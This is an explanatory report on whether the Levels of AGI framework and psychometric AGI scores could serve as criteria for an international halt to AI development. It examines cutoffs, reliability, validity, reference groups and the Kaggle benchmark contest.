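# Levels of AGI and psychometric AGI scores as criteria for halting AI development

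## What a halt criterion is and what it asks of a measurement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to agree to stop AI development before systems get much closer to AGI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open appeal to governments, asks for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". If states agreed to stop at a certain level of general intelligence, they would need a way to tell when a system had reached it.

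A treaty that said only "stop at AGI" would leave its parties free to claim that AGI had arrived years ago or was decades off, because definitions of the term differ so widely. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine prominent definitions and related ideas. One, from OpenAI's charter, requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another counts the chatbots of mid-2023 as AGI already, because they could discuss almost anything.

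A treaty would need a halt criterion, which is a stated condition that obliges the parties to stop specified AI development once it holds. If the condition rests on a scale, it also needs a cutoff, the value at which the condition counts as met. For example, the rule "no party may train a more capable system once any system scores 80% on test T" is a halt criterion, and 80% is its cutoff. Parties can agree on the cutoff and still disagree about how to run the test, or vice versa.

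Softer versions of the idea already exist in company safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of twelve published policies, eight of which contain conditions for halting development. Companies make these promises about their own conduct and mostly check compliance themselves. Expert opinion on going further is mixed. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support for deciding on a pause in development using "red lines", meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, averaged 0.93. Support for using capability thresholds, which take safeguards into account, averaged only 0.50, and this statement was among the most divisive in the survey.

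### Two scales built for other purposes

Two published frameworks offer scales on which a cutoff could be set. Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, sort AI systems into levels by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. They wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and following progress. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores a system from 0 to 100% across ten cognitive domains taken from human intelligence testing, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted to pin down a term whose meaning kept shifting. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%.

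Neither group proposes its scale as a trigger for a halt. Morris and colleagues come closer, saying that shared definitions would support "clear criteria from policymakers and regulators", among other things, but they offer no benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their work as a set of task specifications that anyone can assess by hand, not as an automatic test.

The original purpose matters because a fault that is acceptable in one use may not be in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a study of whether AGI definitions can settle public disputes, argues that a good deal of vagueness is tolerable for people who only want a shared vocabulary, but not for people who need a verdict.

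### Five demands on a binding criterion

Work on AI thresholds and on treaty design suggests five requirements for a halt criterion. Its wording must determine whether it has been met. Rival parties must be able to reproduce the score. The score must also be hard to manipulate and must track the danger that the halt is meant to prevent, and the halt must come early enough to prevent it.

Whoever drafts a halt criterion has to settle its terms before anyone tests a system. Aguilera Briones says any definition should state conditions under which competent evaluators could find that a system fails to meet it. "Better than a human" has no such conditions until someone specifies which humans and which tasks. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise puts clarity first among the properties of a good red line, meaning that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable.

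Even when a threshold is clearly worded, someone has to test whether a system has crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends that several evaluators with access to the same resources agree on the verdict. Of the 98 statements that Schuett and colleagues put to experts, "thresholds should be verifiable by external actors" had the highest average agreement, at 1.56. Current practice falls well short of this. Anterola and colleagues found that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a system has crossed a threshold. They propose a common minimum threshold and a shared measurement procedure. Verification is harder still between states, because each party has to trust evidence about systems that its rivals own and guard.

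Any criterion based on ability has a timing problem, because a system must exist before anyone can test it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a system exists that could cause catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new systems, which takes more invasive measures. They also argue that limits should be conservative because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Their draft limits the computing power used in training, which officials can check before a training run starts.

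Scores also rise in steps from one model to the next. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 30 points apart on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, although OpenAI released other models in between. If the cutoff is 80%, the best existing system scores 70%, and its successor scores 20 points higher, the first evidence that anyone has crossed the cutoff is a finished system at 90%. A useful cutoff would have to be below the dangerous level by at least the size of the next step, which nobody knows in advance. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want "a substantial safety margin" even where capability tests only adjust a limit on computing power. They reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause because a test for known dangers can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

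If a criterion can halt AI development, some people will also try to influence the result. The experts in the survey agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They agreed less strongly that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers ordinarily gain from high benchmark scores, but under a halt criterion a developer gains from a low score, at least near the cutoff, and a competitor that has fallen behind may gain if the leader scores high. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects similar pressure on the conditions for lifting limits, with companies trying to meet the conditions regardless of their intent, while others might try to keep the limits in place after the danger has passed.

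People can try to influence the rule as well as the test. Aguilera Briones therefore asks who wrote a criterion, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it later. On that view, it matters that one of the two scales comes from Google DeepMind, a company that a halt would bind, though this is not evidence that its authors slanted anything.

The remaining requirement is that the score rise and fall with the danger. Finke calls this accuracy and warns that it generally conflicts with being unambiguous. A date or a quantity of computing power is easy to specify but only loosely connected with risk, while it is hard to define precisely whether society has become safer. He would rank accuracy first, preserving national sovereignty second and verifiability third. That ranking rests on the assumption that states already regard AI as a threat comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s.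 Governments less convinced of the danger would probably give more weight to being able to check on one another and to leave an agreement.

A general-intelligence score has a particular problem with accuracy because, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, some strategically important kinds of AI, such as a system able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, could arrive before or after AGI.

### Reliability, standard error and validity

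Testing specialists have names for two of these demands. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. In *Test Reliability*, a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, Livingston (2018) separates three ways scores can differ: from one occasion to the next, from one edition of the test to another, and from one rater to another. All three would matter to treaty partners, because a system might do better on one day than another, a new set of secret questions might be harder than the last, and American and Chinese graders might mark the same answer differently.

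Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A measurement can be consistent and accurate and still lack it. Suppose a man who weighs 75 kilograms steps on a bathroom scale five times and reads 80 each time. The scale is reliable but inaccurate, because someone set the dial wrong. Weighing himself again won't reveal the error, since every reading shares it. If he fixes the dial and then uses his weight to judge how fit he is, the reading is accurate but has poor construct validity as a measure of fitness, because a muscular athlete and a sedentary office worker may weigh the same.

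Anyone can check a scale by placing a known 10-kilogram weight on it. AI benchmarks can't be checked this way. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that, unlike rulers and scales, they measure abstract qualities indirectly, and that no definite metric exists for those qualities. Evidence for a benchmark's validity has to come from argument and from comparison with other measures, and it is often thin. The paper cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks to support its claim that such evidence is systematically lacking.

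A highly reliable benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of policymakers, who want to know whether a system can do mathematics and do not much care how it does on one mathematics benchmark.

Reliability can also be put in the units of the test. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score, meaning the score that error-free testing would give. The usual estimate, which OnlineStatBook's *Standard Error of Measurement* sets out, is

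standard error = s × √(1 − r)

where s is the standard deviation of the test scores (how widely they spread) and r is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. If s is 15 points and r is 0.96, the standard error is 15 × 0.2, or 3 points.

A standard error of three points matters near a cutoff, though it is small for most purposes. If the cutoff is 80 and the errors follow a bell curve, a system whose true score is 78 will score 80 or more about one time in four. A party that disliked the result could ask for a retest with a reasonable chance of a different result, and a system whose true score was exactly 80 would be equally likely to pass or fail.

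### Halting without cause and failing to halt

Any cutoff can lead to two errors. The parties may halt when a system meets the criterion but poses no danger of the kind they feared, or they may fail to halt when a dangerous system does not meet it. Lowering the cutoff makes the first error more common and the second rarer, and raising it does the reverse. A more reliable test reduces both errors, but it does not help with a system that is dangerous in a way the test does not measure, because that system's low score is correct.

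A needless halt and a failure to halt in time do different kinds of harm. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, admit that it would forgo beneficial uses of AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in the technology, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. But they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A needless halt is also easier to undo in principle, since governments can lift it, but they may be slow to do so if Finke is right that some actors would work to keep the limits.

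How probable danger must be to justify a halt depends on how bad each error would be. Let C be the harm from a needless halt, L the harm from a missed one, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Halting has the lower expected harm when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L). A government that considers the two errors equally bad should halt once danger is more likely than not, while one that considers a missed halt 99 times worse should halt once the probability exceeds 1%. The two governments could accept the same test score and the same estimate of the danger it implies, and still disagree about whether to halt.

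States have reasons to disagree about whether an unnecessary halt is worse than a missed one. The leading country gives up its lead by stopping, and a country that is behind may gain. A government that expects rapid economic growth from AI has more to lose from delay. Similar differences appear even where much less is at stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses thresholds that would trigger an outside audit of a company, and expects some stakeholders to be more tolerant of unnecessary audits and others of missed ones. A numerical threshold in a treaty would set the same balance between the two errors for every party, and the parties would have to negotiate it before they knew whose system would reach it first.

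A halt criterion also has to both trigger protection early and support a public verdict. According to Aguilera Briones, a rule for the first purpose can reasonably accept false alarms, while a standard for the second must not. If a treaty cutoff is set low enough to give warning, a state will sometimes be required to stop work on a harmless system. That state will want proof of danger, which a score with a built-in safety margin cannot provide.

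## The Levels of AGI framework and its undefined cutoff

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the Levels of AGI in November 2023, presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and revised it in September 2025. It is a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting experiments. The researchers guess that 100 AI experts asked to define AGI would give 100 related but different answers. So they drew six principles from the nine definitions they reviewed and built a scale that follows the principles.

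### Nine definitions and six principles

Three of the nine definitions have little to do with what a machine can accomplish. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a computer that really has a mind, but scientists don't agree on how to detect one. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, wanted systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Morris and colleagues argue that likeness to a brain can't be a requirement, because modern language models perform well without learning as people do. They also reject Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because it often shows only how easy people are to fool.

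The other six describe abilities. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote the paper, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised AGI as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. This does not specify which tasks or which people. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, stresses the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. OpenAI's test of economically valuable work may miss abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, proposed giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues consider this test narrow and possibly risky because it rewards only profit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered five tasks, including understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Failing some of them might rule a system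 out as AGI, but passing all five would not be enough to qualify it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig held that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. Morris and colleagues answer that breadth is not enough if the system is often wrong.

Their objections to Legg's definition and to Marcus's five tasks both apply to the scale they went on to build, which follows these principles:

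1. Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. It need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. Consider both generality and performance.
3. Count cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones, and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills add to generality, but a system can be AGI without them.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that can do the tasks qualifies even if nobody has released it.
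5. Choose realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to score than traditional benchmarks.
6. Define stages on the way to AGI, not just an endpoint.

Judging systems by their potential suits a halt criterion, because a system can then meet the standard before its developer releases it. The preference for realistic tasks is harder to use in one, because Morris and colleagues expect the best tasks to be open-ended and to need human judgement to score, which gives rival governments more to argue about than an answer key would.

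### Performance and generality in one table

Morris and colleagues rate systems on two dimensions, performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it does that well). Each level has a narrow version, for systems with a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general version, for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues chose the examples below in 2023.

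| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
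| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

A system at the 90th percentile on a task does it at least as well as 90 out of 100 adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English.

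Narrow systems are fairly easy to place. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess, and chess players are ranked. A general system has a different percentile on each task, and these have to be combined into one level. Morris and colleagues do this by setting a minimum percentile that a system must reach on most cognitive tasks. For a Competent AGI, the minimum is the 50th percentile, though the system may do far better on some tasks.

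Existing definitions of AGI fall at widely different levels in the table. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1 and OpenAI's at Level 4. Several others, including Legg's, best fit Level 2, Competent AGI, so that is the most natural meaning of "AGI" in a treaty to "stop at AGI". Morris and colleagues also think that reaching Level 2 may bring rapid social change.

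### Where people have placed real systems

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors Competent at writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. They therefore classed the systems as Emerging AGI overall. They based these ratings, which they call approximate, on published descriptions and their own experience of using the systems.

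Mathematics has since become a strength of such models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, Benjamin Todd pointed out that the 2025 revision still lists Emerging AGI as reached and Competent AGI as not reached. He agreed that AGI had not arrived. The best models could perform at gold-medal level in the mathematics Olympiad and finish coding tasks of several hours at an expert level, but they were still worse than almost all people at running a project for more than a couple of days and at learning from experience over more than about a week.

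OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that the company said AGI might have arrived or be close. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declared that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Legg called such announcements premature and kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his remarks to the *Financial Times*. He did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. Agüera y Arcas still maintained in Musser's article that AGI had come with the first language models.

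The levels explain part of this disagreement. Legg and Agüera y Arcas need not disagree about any fact, since Agüera y Arcas accepts Level 1 as AGI and Legg requires a higher level. But Legg and Brockman reached opposite conclusions about the same system, Astra, and if they were arguing over whether it was Competent, the framework could not settle the question.

### "Most" tasks, with no list and no number

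Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their generality dimension leaves open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory. They left the benchmark to others, saying that the work is too complex and should involve people from many organisations and disciplines.

"Levels of AGI" comes closest to giving a number in a footnote, but does not set one: "We hesitate to specify the precise number or percentage of tasks". It mentions 90% only as an example of a rule it is not setting. It suggests that the right figure is "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, because people with general intelligence can't do everything either. Yet the main text requires the stated performance on "most" tasks, and says that a system passing "the majority" of a benchmark can have the level. A majority could be as low as 51%, which is not a very high percentage.

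The gap is wide enough to change a system's rating by two levels. Suppose testers agree on a set of 20 tasks and on how a system performed on each. The system reaches the 90th percentile on 11 tasks, at least the 50th on 17 (including those 11), and the Emerging standard on all 20.

If a majority of tasks is enough, the system is Expert, because 11 is more than half of 20. If the rule is 80%, a level requires 16 tasks, and the system is Competent. If the rule is 90%, a level requires 18 tasks, and the system is only Emerging because it is one task short of Competent. A treaty that ordered a halt at Competent AGI would therefore stop development under the first two rules and allow it under the 90% rule.

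The result also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. Suppose one of the three tasks on which the system falls below the 50th percentile is "planning". A government objects that planning a journey, a budget and a building project are separate tasks, and the testers agree to split them. The system is still only Emerging on each, but there are now 22 tasks. The 11 Expert results are now exactly half of the total, not a majority, and the 17 results at the 50th percentile or above are 77%, short of 80%.

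| Share of tasks required | Level with 20 tasks | Level after splitting "planning" |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Expert | Competent |
| 80% | Competent | Emerging |
| 90% | Emerging | Emerging |

If learning new skills is a compulsory task, a system below the 50th percentile at it is Emerging, whatever share of tasks is required. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality in their principles, but when they discuss testing, they ask whether such tasks should be compulsory without answering. The answer could have decided how real systems were rated, since Todd saw long-term learning from experience as one of the weaknesses of the models of early 2026.

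A system can qualify for two different levels on the same task. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, as Expert for the quality of its images. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write prompts that get its best results. Their principle of judging potential supports the higher rating, but they also want benchmarks that measure "deployed rather than idealized performance", which supports the lower one. A developer facing a halt would presumably argue for the lower rating, based on the results ordinary users get.

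### A benchmark that keeps growing

Nobody can list everything a sufficiently general system might do, so Morris and colleagues want any AGI test to be a living benchmark, a test suite to which testers keep adding tasks under an agreed procedure. This also has a practical advantage, because a developer can't prepare a system for tasks that don't exist yet.

When the list of tasks is open-ended, it is much easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has. If a level required matching people at every ordinary task, one failure would show that the system had not reached it. The paper's threshold is "several" tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Passing tasks never gives the same certainty, because the system might fail the next one. Morris and colleagues accept this, and for practical purposes they would assume that once a system passes most of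 the benchmark, including newly added tasks, any undiscovered failures are too specialised or unusual to matter.

These two rules can give opposite answers. A system that reaches the Competent standard on 60 of 100 tasks is Competent under the majority rule. If people can typically do the other 40, it is not Competent under the other rule, because it has failed far more than several. The very high percentage in the footnote would remove most of the conflict, but someone would first have to choose the number.

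A dispute over a halt would favour the government that wanted to carry on, because it would need to find only a few everyday tasks that its best system fails. Todd's examples from early 2026 include getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, piloting a drone, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. Newer models may manage some of these, but the government could look for others. Its opponents would have to defend the system's performance across the whole range of tasks, and then argue that the remaining failures don't matter.

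### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues grade the way people use a system separately from its ability. Their six levels of autonomy run from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI acts as a fully autonomous agent. In between, the AI serves as a tool for routine sub-tasks, a consultant that a person calls on, an equal collaborator, and an "expert" that leads the work while a person gives guidance. (The last of these has nothing to do with the Expert level of performance, a coincidence that treaty drafters would need to watch.)

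"Levels of AGI" says that greater capability "unlocks" more autonomy but does not determine it. The paper describes fully autonomous agents as likely to become workable at the Exceptional level or above. The designers and users of a highly capable system may still choose to keep it as a tool, for safety or other reasons.

A halt criterion based on performance and generality ignores how much autonomy people give a system. A criterion set at Expert AGI would apply to an Expert model that only answers questions under close supervision, but not to an Emerging model that someone had given a bank account and left to run by itself. The second case is realistic. Morris and colleagues note that a system at Level 1 (Emerging) overall may perform at Level 2 or 3 on some tasks, which may be enough to unlock more autonomy for those tasks. Todd credited some models with several hours of expert coding,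 although he thought that generation of models had not reached Competent AGI.

There are still reasons to leave autonomy out of the criterion. Autonomy depends partly on the software and permissions that people put around a model, and they can change these in an afternoon, long after the test. A rule triggered by autonomous use would also take effect only after the model was built and in use. However, ignoring autonomy would mean halting some systems that their developers had well under control.

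### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues hope that their levels will be useful in the same way as the levels of driving automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving features from 0, for no automation, to 5, for a feature that can drive wherever a typically skilled human could. Morris and colleagues say this standard allowed clear discussion of policy and progress on self-driving vehicles.

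However, the manufacturer decides a car's level under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level. The level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and the manufacturer typically bases it on its knowledge of the design, development and testing. Poor performance does not automatically change the level; for example, a Level 5 feature that comes to a road it can't handle remains Level 5.

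Governments have accepted this. Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* describes the 2016 US federal policy, under which manufacturers determined the level of their own systems and the road safety agency reviewed the choice and advised them if it disagreed. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* sets out a method for sorting features into levels, but outside researchers still need the manufacturer's description of how drivers should use a feature to sort it correctly.

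Letting manufacturers assign the driving levels of their own cars makes sense because the levels describe how the work of driving is divided between person and car. At Level 2 a person must supervise the car, and at Level 4 nobody has to. The manufacturer chooses that division when it designs the feature, so the level it reports is informative. An AI developer can't choose in the same way whether its language model matches the median skilled adult at most tasks. It has to test the model, and under a halt criterion it would have a strong reason to report a low level. If a treaty let developers assign their own levels, each would decide for itself whether it had to halt.

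The Levels of AGI are also a ranking, unlike SAE International's levels of driving automation. SAE warns that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 and that its levels imply no order of merit or technical sophistication. It also says that falling short of a level does not make a feature unsafe. A halt criterion based on the Levels of AGI would depend on the ranking to define when AI had become too capable.

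Legislators have nonetheless used the driving levels. SAE International mentions state laws that define "autonomous" as roughly Level 3 and above, so a scale without a test can evidently have a place in law. But a car maker that claims Level 4 tells customers they needn't watch the road, and if the claim is false, everyday driving may soon reveal it. A developer that wrongly placed its model at Emerging would face no such everyday check.

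### The case for a vocabulary without a test

Morris and colleagues could fairly reply that these criticisms concern a task they never took on. They wanted to clarify what an AGI benchmark should measure before anyone built one. People who use their terms can at least say whether they disagree about breadth, depth, or what a particular system can do. Google DeepMind has since treated the levels as a first step and added an evaluation method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

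Aguilera Briones, who rates AGI definitions by how well they can support public verdicts, gives the framework high marks for making breadth part of the definition and for being explicit about autonomy. It gets only "partial" for whether competent parties could agree on a test result, how precisely it specifies the human standard, and whether its verdicts would stay comparable over time. Aguilera Briones thinks that having several levels makes it harder to keep changing what counts as AGI, but no procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. These ratings are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says independent raters still need to test the method.

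A treaty could adopt the levels and specify the missing parts in an annex: the tasks, the required share, any compulsory tasks, and whose use of the system counts. But governments would probably negotiate the annex already knowing the results from existing systems. In the 20-task example, a government whose leading company had built that system could easily see that an 80% rule would halt the company's work and a 90% rule would not.

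## Which humans the machine is compared with

A treaty that used percentiles would also have to name a reference group, the people the machine is compared with, because the same performance can rank differently in different groups. A runner who finishes in the middle of a village fun run would come last in an Olympic final at the same speed.

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with "a well-educated adult". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing systems with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma, and who mirror the population in characteristics like age and sex.

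### One calculus test, three percentiles

Suppose 1,000 adults who finished school and an AI system take the same calculus test. Only 100 of the adults can do calculus. The other 900 never learned it or have forgotten it, and score zero. The system outscores all 900 of them, but only 30 of the 100 who know calculus.

Suppose also that 300 of the 1,000 are university graduates, which is one way to read "well-educated". Of these graduates, 80 can do calculus and 220 can't. The system outscores 24 of the 80 and all of the 220.

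| Reference group | People in the group | People the system outscores | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who can do calculus | 100 | 30 | 30th |
| University graduates | 300 | 244 | 81st |
| Adults who finished upper secondary school | 1,000 | 930 | 93rd |

Morris and colleagues set the threshold for Competent at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and the system falls well short of it. If the same percentages were applied to the sample of school-leavers, the same answers would rate as Expert.

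The gap is larger for rarer skills. If a share q of the sample has the skill, and the system outscores everyone without it and a share s of those with it, the system outscores 1 − q + qs of the sample. In the calculus example, that is 1 − 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.3), or 93%. If only one person in 100 has the skill, even a weak performance reaches the 99th percentile. The choice of group hardly matters for a skill that nearly every adult has, such as reading a bus timetable.

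"A well-educated adult" is harder to use because it describes one imagined person. An engineer and a historian are both well educated, but perhaps only the engineer can still solve an integral. Burnell and colleagues cite the work of Hendrycks and colleagues among earlier efforts that they think lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Some benchmarks don't use percentiles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest built around abstract visual puzzles, describes a human study showing that people with no prior training can solve every task in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. That finding doesn't show how a system would rank among people.

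For specialised work, a sample of the general population is a poor comparison group near the top of the scale, because someone who has just begun calculus and someone who has mastered it both score above the 90th percentile. Skilled adults are a better comparison group, but testers must decide who counts as skilled and find enough of them for every task.

### Ten faculties and a three-stage protocol

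Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, and the last two in the table combine several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers | An example from the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the environment | Recognising objects in a scene |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Controlling a computer |
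| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | Learning by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deducing what follows from a set of rules |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Estimating the chance that an answer is right |
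| Executive functions | Directing thought and action toward goals | Planning |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in a particular domain | Working out how objects will fall |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Negotiating |

They hypothesise that a system needs all ten faculties to be both highly capable and highly general, and that a serious weakness in any of them will probably make it fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. But they say researchers have yet to demonstrate how each faculty relates to practical performance. The taxonomy leaves out a system's propensities, such as how willing it is to take risks, which they want others to measure separately.

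Their protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad suite of tasks covering every faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, and the suite should vary in difficulty and format, because quirks of format can inflate or depress a score. The tasks should be held out and kept secret so that no developer can train a system on them, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Google DeepMind has begun work on making such testing trustworthy. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for benchmarks of proprietary models.

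In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. If the system can search the web during a history quiz, the people can too. Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample to capture the full range of human ability. They set the minimum at upper secondary education because many real-world situations call for knowledge that people typically develop by adulthood and through schooling.

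In the third stage, testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These percentages make up its cognitive profile. Testers first have to combine many task results into one score per faculty, either by averaging them or by using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. The two methods can rank the same system differently, so a treaty would have to specify which one to use.

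### Profiles without a cutoff

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles and do not call any of them AGI. A system below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability.

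The paper is slightly inconsistent about the most capable profile. In the text, the system is at the 99th percentile on every faculty, but in the caption of the accompanying chart it outperforms the best person in the sample on every faculty, which is a stricter condition.

Few people could beat the median on all ten faculties, even though it sounds like an average performance. If the faculties were unrelated, a person would have one chance in two on each, and only one person in 1,024 would beat all ten medians. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real proportion would be higher. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in 11. A treaty with this cutoff would set a standard that most educated adults can't meet.

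Treaty drafters who used such profiles would have to choose ten cutoffs, or one cutoff and a rule for combining ten results.

Burnell and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty in a profile. The tasks may be poor, for example because the prompts are badly written or too alike. The tasks may also fail to isolate the faculty they are supposed to measure, or a system may have seen the answers in training. Finally, AI systems are partly random, so a system can give very different results when it repeats a task.

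*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that Burnell co-wrote, measured this randomness on 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8% of families on average when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one of five models had already failed, so these figures probably overstate how often models fail easy tasks in general. They still show that a system's rank among humans depends on whether testers count one attempt or require consistency. A fair comparison would hold people to the same rule, since they also make mistakes on easy questions.

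### What the Kaggle competition produced

Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill them, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, invited the public to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. The contest, announced in a post also titled *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, offered $200,000 in prizes for entries submitted between March 17 and April 16, 2026.

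In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a winner of the executive-functions track describes their entry, Turn Bench. In one set of games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku identified starting a farm it could no longer finish in time as a critical mistake, but kept building it. In the other set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which in battle. All five people who tried these battle games found them trivial.

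Five people are far too few to estimate a percentile. Even if they were a random sample, all five finding the games easy would be consistent with as few as 55% of the population finding them easy. The winner also concedes that nothing yet links a good score on Turn Bench to performing well at real work.

Another entry reports no human comparison in its results. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a test in which models assign employees to shifts, with between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill. Software computes the best possible schedule, and the model gets a score from 0 to 100 against it. The top model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 100 on the small problems and 53.8 on the large ones. Two governments could easily agree on those scores because a computer does the marking, but they couldn't tell from them whether a typical adult would score above or below 53.8.

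The organisers promised results for June 1. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a site that promotes software-building tools. The piece also repeats complaints from an online forum that AI had written another winning entry, but does not confirm them.

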